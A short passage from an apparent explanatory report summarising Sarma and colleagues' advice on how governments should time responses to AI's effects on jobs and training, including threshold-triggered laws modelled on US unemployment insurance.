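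For jobs and education, Sarma and colleagues recommend responding to effects that have already appeared. Acting on AI's abilities alone would have meant closing radiology courses in 2016, as Hinton advised, and hospitals would now be short of radiologists. But waiting makes the response late, because a fall in hiring is hard to detect early and training programmes take years to set up. A government can avoid part of the delay by passing a law in advance that takes effect when a chosen statistic crosses a threshold. The United States already does this with unemployment insurance, which pays benefits for longer in states where unemployment has risen above a set level.

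Such rules work only if the effects build up slowly enough for statistics to show them in time. Sarma and colleagues warn that this may not happen if very capable AI arrives in the next few years, in which case governments would have to make their most important decisions before they knew how long the lag was.
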